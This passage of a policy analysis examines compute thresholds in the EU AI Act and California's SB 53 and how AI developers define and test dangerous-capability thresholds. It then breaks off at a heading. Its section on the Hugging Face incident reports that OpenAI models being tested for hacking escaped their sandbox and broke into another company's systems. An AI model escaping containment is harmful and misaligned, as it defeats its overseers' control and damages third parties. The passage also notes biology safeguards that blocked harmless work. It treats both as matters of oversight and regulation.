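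Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. At the same rate, a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 would have cost about $70,000, which is within reach of many university departments. These figures cover only the chips for the final training run, at $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. At that price, the runs would cost this little only if the chips ran at more than 70% of their peak speed. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, the two larger runs would cost about $10 million and $100 million at the same rental price.

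The Commission chose the EU's lower threshold, also 10^23, separately and for a different reason. A recital in the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. To find the corresponding amount of compute, the Commission examined eight models of roughly that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different figure during its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of the models behind it were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the new threshold and another 126 that might have.

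### What the EU counts

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on which operations count towards it. For the upper threshold, the AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital explains that this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model has produced).

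Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. Because scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training, Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for adding other compute. Fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out would hardly change the total. Counting it would also force developers to recalculate the total each time they or a customer fine-tuned a model.

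The point about size soon weakened. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute budget for R1, its reasoning model, on post-training. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. They admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. In *Beyond Training*, a paper on governing AI models after their release, Ansari (2026) calls this framework the most technically detailed defence of compute thresholds.

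The report came out of a group of outside experts whose work, according to the European Commission (2025), informed the guidelines. The guidelines have a similar starting point, which is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The main cases are these:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
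| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
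| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

For a model below the upper threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. When checking whether the model has passed 10^23 FLOP, the provider can therefore ignore compute used to generate synthetic data.

Providers must estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission and give the figure to two significant digits. If it is below, they must keep tracking compute for as long as they develop the model, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision,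 so switching to faster, less precise arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

The exclusion with the largest effect concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose that a developer has a teacher with 400 billion parameters, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It pre-trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, has the teacher write another trillion tokens, and trains the student on those as well. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, compared with six for training on one. The count for the student is:

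- pre-training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24
- generating the teacher's text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23
- training on that text: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23

The total is about 2.8 × 10^24, just over a quarter of the EU threshold. If the teacher's own training counted, the total would be more than five times the threshold.

The rule on discarded samples can instead raise the total. If the teacher generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth, generating the text would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the student's total to just under 10^25, even though the student would be trained on the same amount of text in both cases. The Commission reasons that the developer could not have selected the best samples without generating the others.

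The difference between merging and distillation could also decide whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro exceeds 10^25 FLOP, since its pre-training alone used just under that amount. If DeepSeek combined the weights of its specialist models, the compute used to train them counts and would quite possibly take the total over 10^25. If it trained one model to imitate the specialists, their training doesn't count, but the imitation stage does.

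Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to prefer the methods it leaves out, and that new training methods may appear faster than regulators can write rules for them.

SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, but it has no equivalent of the Commission's list, so developers in California have to work out for themselves whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data they discard. Distillation raises the same problem as in the EU. Curl (2025) warns in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could train a large teacher and release only a distilled student with similar abilities and a much smaller count. If the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, the developer would still be a frontier developer, but its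 transparency reports would not have to cover the student, the model the public would use.

Neither count includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after release, though Ansari points out that longer reasoning at that stage can make the model more capable.

### When another company modifies the model

Thousands of businesses fine-tune models that they did not train. If each had to add the original developer's compute to its own, any company that slightly adjusted a large model would have a model above the threshold. The Commission avoids this by treating a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

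The Commission made the test relative to the original model's training compute because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one. Training a 400-billion-parameter model takes 100 times as much compute as training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. If the number of parameters stays the same, using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much data as the original developer used. A fixed number would have been stricter for companies that modify large models than for those that modify small ones.

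If a company that modifies a model doesn't know how much compute went into the original and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. If the company knew that the original was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, its limit would be a third of that amount, 4 × 10^25, which is twelve times the substitute for a model with systemic risk. Companies that modify very large models therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute went into them.

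A company whose modification meets the one-third criterion must document only its own changes and the data it used to make them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it is mainly meant for future ones.

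The test also leaves a gap just below the upper threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25. The modification is only 22% of the original, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company's count includes only its own work and stays below 10^25. Under the indicative criterion, neither company has systemic-risk duties, although a single company that did all the training would. The Commission could still try to close this gap by designating the model.

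SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold, covering any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model, according to the California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so whether a fine-tuned model is covered depends on how the law's general definitions apply.

### A fine-tuned model in the EU and California

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are publicly available. The original developer trained it with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP and uses it to answer customers in the EU and California. That is a lot of fine-tuning for a customer-service product. It would cover more than 400 billion tokens and cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

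In the EU, the limit is a third of 1.2 × 10^26, or 4 × 10^25. The company has used 10^24, a fortieth of that limit, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model, and the original developer keeps the duties for systemic risk. The answer would be the same if the company did not know how much compute the original took, since 10^24 is also below the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24.

There is one exception, which does not depend on compute. If the original developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, and the company builds the model into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat the company as the provider. It would then be responsible for a model with systemic risk even if it had done no fine-tuning. A business that uses open-weight models in Europe should probably check the licence for such an exclusion before it counts operations.

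In California, the first step is to decide whether the fine-tuned version is a frontier model. Curl reads the law as adding the original developer's pre-training compute to the company's fine-tuning compute. On that reading, the total is 1.21 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, so the fine-tuned version is a frontier model.

Curl worries that the company might then be a frontier developer. His example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service, it "might technically qualify", although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. With revenue far above $500 million, it would also be a *large* frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily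 tell whether the model was above the threshold.

The definition of a frontier developer largely resolves this worry because it depends on the developer's own computing power. In the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The duties in SB 53 fall on frontier developers. The company in the example used 10^24 operations, 1% of what it would need, so it is not a frontier developer even if its model is a frontier model. The same goes for Airbnb unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own on a model, which would cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

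The broader reading, which counts the original training run in the company's share, would make the words about what the person "has used" almost meaningless. It would also conflict with the bill's purpose. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 is aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models, who use an extraordinary amount of compute. That description does not fit a hotel-booking site with a customised chatbot. A lawyer could still argue for the broader reading because the condition refers back to the technical specification of a frontier model. If that specification includes the original training run, perhaps the company's share should include it too.

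Curl proposes that California's Department of Technology count cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to make, so it can't do this by itself. The change also seems unnecessary for companies like Airbnb.

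His opposite worry is harder to dismiss. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could build products close to the frontier by fine-tuning open-weight models. SB 53 would place few or no duties on them because of the same condition that protects Airbnb.

It could even leave a new frontier model without any frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. On Curl's reading, the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so neither would have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a serious incident. In the EU, the second company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because its training would use 44%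 as much compute as the original.

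## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

California's training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the most capable models on the market. The best evidence is a post on X from 4 December 2026, in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, and some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家.

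McCandlish gave no figure for any model and didn't say which ones were below the threshold, and "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above it. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, thinks the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more than 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov was replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. If Nesov is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the next strongest.

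McCandlish also didn't explain how the compute was counted. According to backslashN, he later confirmed that the total includes post-training, but that doesn't tell us whether Anthropic includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU generally counts that compute, and SB 53 doesn't address it. A model trained largely on text from a bigger Claude model could therefore be below 10^26 by one method and above it by another.

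McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series, and after the disclosure roughly halved the estimate of the hardware behind it. Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 in mid-2025, and that estimate now looks more doubtful.

McCandlish argued for stricter regulation, including a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. He expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this while the other laboratories keep their figures secret, and Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for efficiency. Still, it has little reason to invent a claim that would bring more of its own models under regulation.

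### The Hugging Face incident

The disclosure is about capable models, which are not necessarily dangerous. An earlier incident, in July 2026, comes closer to testing whether the law covers models that cause harm. OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident even though no disclosure rule required it to. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the regulations because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone.

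KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different explanation. SB 53 requires developers to report a safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the severity of the harm or the size of the models.

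KQED's explanation is stronger because it holds regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. Even with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^24, OpenAI would not have had to report a break-in that hurt nobody. McCandlish may also be right, since outsiders don't know how much training compute the models used. If it was below 10^26, California would have to change both its definition of an incident and its compute threshold to cover a similar break-in.

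OpenAI's requested changes address only the first of these. The company wants SB 53 to apply to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. But a model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under the law, so the law still wouldn't cover the same break-in by a smaller model. California's review of its AI safety laws, published in November 2026, also recommends wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

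### Better methods lower the compute a capability needs

A model trained in 2026 can match an older one with much less compute because developers have found better model designs, training methods and ways to select data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Over time, the compute needed for a given capability falls below any fixed threshold, even if no developer is trying to avoid regulation.

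The speed depends on how much less compute developers need each year for the same result. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years

compute needed = original compute ÷ *g*^*t*

The compute needed for a capability falls from an initial 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 once *g*^*t* reaches 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*. The table gives *t* for four rates, and its last column applies each rate to a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold.

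| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10^23 |

At any of these rates, a developer could now reproduce the capability with far less compute than California's threshold. At a factor of three or more, the compute needed would also be below the EU's threshold.

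It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also a guess, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26, right at California's threshold. A comparison with an older model at least confirms that the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. Anthropic has since surpassed Grok-3's capability with models trained on less than 10^26, but nobody can calculate a yearly rate from this comparison without those models' exact totals.

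OpenAI's published data suggest that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

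That doesn't mean compute requirements are falling seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model for longer, and separating the two causes would require knowing the compute behind each model. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code could improve more on this test than on other tasks.

The rate may not stay constant either. McCandlish expects capability to improve faster as AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of three in the first year and six in the second, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 20 months, compared with 25 months at a steady factor of three. A legislature that reviewed its threshold every two years would be just in time at the steady rate but too late at the faster one.

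### Distillation

Distillation can also pass capabilities from a larger model to one below a compute threshold, because the smaller model's training compute total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 owes part of its ability to distillation from the larger Claude Mythos 5.

Distillation is less of a problem than algorithmic progress for a law meant to give early warning. Somebody has to train the teacher model first, and if it is above the threshold, regulators can learn about its abilities before the copies appear. But they lose track of the capability as it spreads. Ansari points out that developers can now compress abilities that used to need a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. Regulators can't use a cloud company's records to find out who is running such a model, and nobody can take it back once people have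 downloaded it.

The early warning also fails if the teacher's developer is outside the law's reach. A company in California could build a product by training a student on the outputs of a foreign model whose developer has never reported anything to the state. The student's training compute would be below 10^26 operations, and no one in California would have examined the teacher.

### Reinforcement learning and computation during use

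Much of the recent improvement in models comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss after pre-training does not reflect this later stage. In his figures, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, while o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scores 142.5.

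Compute thresholds include reinforcement learning, but it may add very little to the count compared with how much it improves capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. If o1 had the same pre-training, and reinforcement learning made up 20% of its total compute, the share that one estimate gives for DeepSeek's R1, then o1 took about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would be above the EU's threshold and below California's, so neither law would treat o1 differently from GPT-4o.

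Loss itself would be a worse threshold in this respect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold would reflect some algorithmic progress, because better pre-training methods lower the loss. But GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Loss is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. Kaplan argues that developers could make it look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model.

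Users can get still more out of a model by spending computation on each task, whether by letting it reason for longer, having it try many times, or connecting it to tools and a memory so that it works as an agent. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which repeated attempts and longer reasoning reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. No measurement supports that factor of 100, but the arithmetic of a single task shows why extra attempts are attractive.

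Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is below both thresholds. If someone has the model attempt a problem 10,000 times and write 100,000 tokens on each attempt, at two operations per parameter for each token, the total is

2 × 10^11 × 10^4 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is one thirty-thousandth of the compute used in training. At Heim and Koessler's price for training, it would cost $140. The actual cost might be several times higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. The total counted under the law stays at 6 × 10^24 no matter how many attempts the user makes.

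Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one succeeded. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack works, so 10,000 tries may be nearly as good as a much better model. A novice with 10,000 different sets of instructions for making a biological weapon has no easy way to pick the right one. Considering only this mechanism, training compute is therefore likely to be a worse guide to the risk of hacking than to the risk of biological misuse.

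Critics disagree about how useful the compute threshold still is. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari also reports that Pistillo and colleagues still consider thresholds practical if regulators add capability tests and monitor models after release. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier" but would keep the threshold as a first screen. That seems about right. Hardly anyone could have built a leading model with 10^22 operations in 2026, so compute still rules out a great many models, though it is much less useful for ranking the rest.

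### Catching too many models

The EU threshold may miss new models, and it also covers old ones that have fallen far behind. Inflection-2 passed 10^25 in 2023, according to its developer, so the Act would presume that it has high-impact capabilities if someone put it on the European market today. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, is far more capable, but its pre-training used just under 10^25.

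A compute threshold can also catch large models with limited abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that turns text into video can count as general-purpose. If it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes it belongs in the stricter category, even though it can't write software or explain a laboratory procedure. Its provider would have to persuade the Commission that it doesn't belong there.

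The number of models above both thresholds will probably grow quickly. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning's method starts with the total computation available for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate projection based on the supply and use of chips gave a factor of 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1.

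They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other uses. To divide the training share among models of different sizes, they followed the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of all training compute. The simulation drew models at random from each size range until it had used up the compute for that range. The size of the largest run was uncertain, so Kumar and Manning let it take anywhere from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute.

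A simplified example shows why the totals climb. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP in one year to train all the models they release, and the largest model uses 30% of it, or 3 × 10^26. Suppose also that most of the compute goes to models trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, only some of which are above California's threshold. If total compute quadruples the next year and is divided the same way, that range becomes 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27, and every model in it is above the threshold. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would avoid this growth.

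The forecast counts models, which is different from counting legal duties, because some models will never reach the European market and one company may have a dozen. But Epoch's database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify existing models could add to the total. Kumar and Manning think their medians are more likely to be too low than too high because of the gaps in the database.

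Little data exists yet to test the forecast's early years. Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in mid-2025, only a few months after the forecast. Steady annual percentage growth from the April 2025 figures to the forecast's medians would give about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to suspect that 11 is too high. The method assumes that training runs grow in step with total spending, but a leading laboratory has advanced the frontier with models that stayed below 10^26.

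Whether covering more models is over-inclusive depends on the danger. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon in 2025 will be about as dangerous in 2028 unless defences improve. Better training methods will also make a typical 10^25 model in 2028 more capable than one from 2025. For this risk, many of the additional models may warrant coverage. Hacking is different, because defenders can use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses before people with older models exploit them. A model two years behind the frontier might then add little hacking risk, in which case most of the 165 would be harmless in this respect.

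### When a rough filter is good enough

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept many of these errors if crossing the threshold leads only to a closer examination. On this view, the threshold has to catch nearly all the dangerous models, and it doesn't matter much how many harmless ones it also catches.

The defence fails if the threshold is too high, however good the tests are. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models, five of them are above the threshold, and regulators detect 80% of the dangerous models they test. They would find four, and perfect tests would find only one more. If a lower threshold covered 15 of the dangerous models, the same imperfect tests would find 12. The disclosure about Claude suggests 10^26 is becoming too high, while 10^25 still has some margin for the largest laboratories, though less for efficient developers such as DeepSeek.

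It also fails if the law has no second stage. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that excluded foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53 and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. California therefore uses compute as the final test of which models are covered, though even defenders of compute thresholds consider compute too crude for that. The EU is in a better position because the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold and designate one below it. But a provider doesn't have to notify the Commission about a model below 10^25 FLOP, so officials have to learn of the danger some other way.

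The second stage can also fail if too many models reach it. Kumar and Manning's interval implies that an average of between 20 and 75 additional models a year will pass 10^25 until the end of 2028. If the regulator has enough specialists to study only ten of them properly, it needs another way to choose the ten, and in practice that choice will decide which models get serious scrutiny.

Finally, a closer examination cannot prevent harm that happens before it is finished. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack, which is the kind of test that a compute threshold is supposed to trigger. A law that relies on such tests also has to require developers to contain their models securely during testing.

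## How are cut-offs for dangerous capabilities written and tested?

A compute threshold can determine which models are tested, but for now AI developers mostly decide for themselves which results count as dangerous. They do this in safety frameworks, which laws such as SB 53 require the largest developers to publish. The frameworks contain capability thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, describes these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as capability levels that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards.

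Each threshold is a sentence describing what a model could do or help someone do. To apply it, a company has to choose tests, decide which scores are worrying, and judge whether the results match that description.

### How three companies word their thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapon threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the novel-weapon threshold if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

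OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, according to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done anyway, which OpenAI defines by the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could give therefore counts under OpenAI's baseline but not Anthropic's.

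*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes OpenAI for not specifying whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify a proportion either.

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests hacking ability and restricts it in its public models. In *Claude Opus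 4.8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this arrangement "more than a little nuts".

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the probable cause. OpenAI's counterpart is its self-improvement category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers that category's High threshold low enough, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

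Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The same update combined automated AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

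### From a sentence to a decision

Anthropic's novel-weapon threshold covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The scenario is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, but without any of the few hundred specialists who could design such a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of one of these specialists for the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it.

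Nobody can test this directly without developing a weapon, so Anthropic combines several substitutes. The table shows three of them. The first two results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests published with its release in September. The third comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May.

| Test | Result that would suggest a crossing | Actual result |
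|---|---|---|
| Experts plan a catastrophic attack with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | A rating of 4, comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 from biologists; no expert gave a 4 |
| Biologists without specialist knowledge compete with specialists, all using the model | Non-specialists do as well | Specialists slightly ahead |
| The model analyses and designs RNA sequences, a task that 57 skilled people have also done | Average score above the 75th percentile of those people, then above the best of them | Opus 4.8 below the 75th percentile on design, above the 90th on prediction |

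Only the RNA task has an exact warning score, and no formula combines the results. Anthropic considers success on the RNA task necessary but not sufficient for developing new weapons, so even a model that beat all 57 people would not automatically cross the threshold.

Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the cut-off. Its experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, that its doses and yields were guesses, and that it made errors of scale that only a user with expertise would catch. The chemistry ratings depended heavily on who gave them. Two experts put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

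For an individual model, Anthropic's staff write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The officer and the chief executive jointly approve the broader risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The board and an internal trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks anyway.

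The policy no longer has a numerical safety margin. The 2023 version required tests to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a warning would come well before further scaling took a model over the threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to predict how far a model was from the threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

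Anthropic now leaves some margin for error by applying safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Although it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the novel-weapon threshold, it restricted the model's help with biology research that could serve both medicine and weapons. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Only vetted users get Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions. Early safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the previous model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work.

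*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. But it notes that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the biological and chemical evidence, though it had arranged one for other risks.

### What an uplift trial can show

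"Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using a model. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well they do.

Small trials are often inconclusive. Suppose 20 novices attempt a task with a model and 20 without it, and six succeed with the model but only two without. The success rate has tripled, but if the model made no difference and eight of the 40 were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least six of them in the model group about 12% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the model helps, nor does it show that the model is safe.

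In an exercise Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group, five PhD-level biologists each teamed up with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

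Anthropic concludes that generalists can largely make up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. That is worrying for a threshold about replacing experts, but five teams are too few to establish it. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five.

The exercise also had no group working without the model, so it didn't measure uplift. The closest evidence is the opinion of seven of nine participants that the task would have been impossible without the model. A plan on paper also leaves out the laboratory work, where many weapons projects would presumably fail.

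A trial in a real laboratory would solve that last problem but takes much longer. In explaining the February rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results remain ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models, so even a clear result would apply to an older model.

### Tests that models pass and abilities that testers miss

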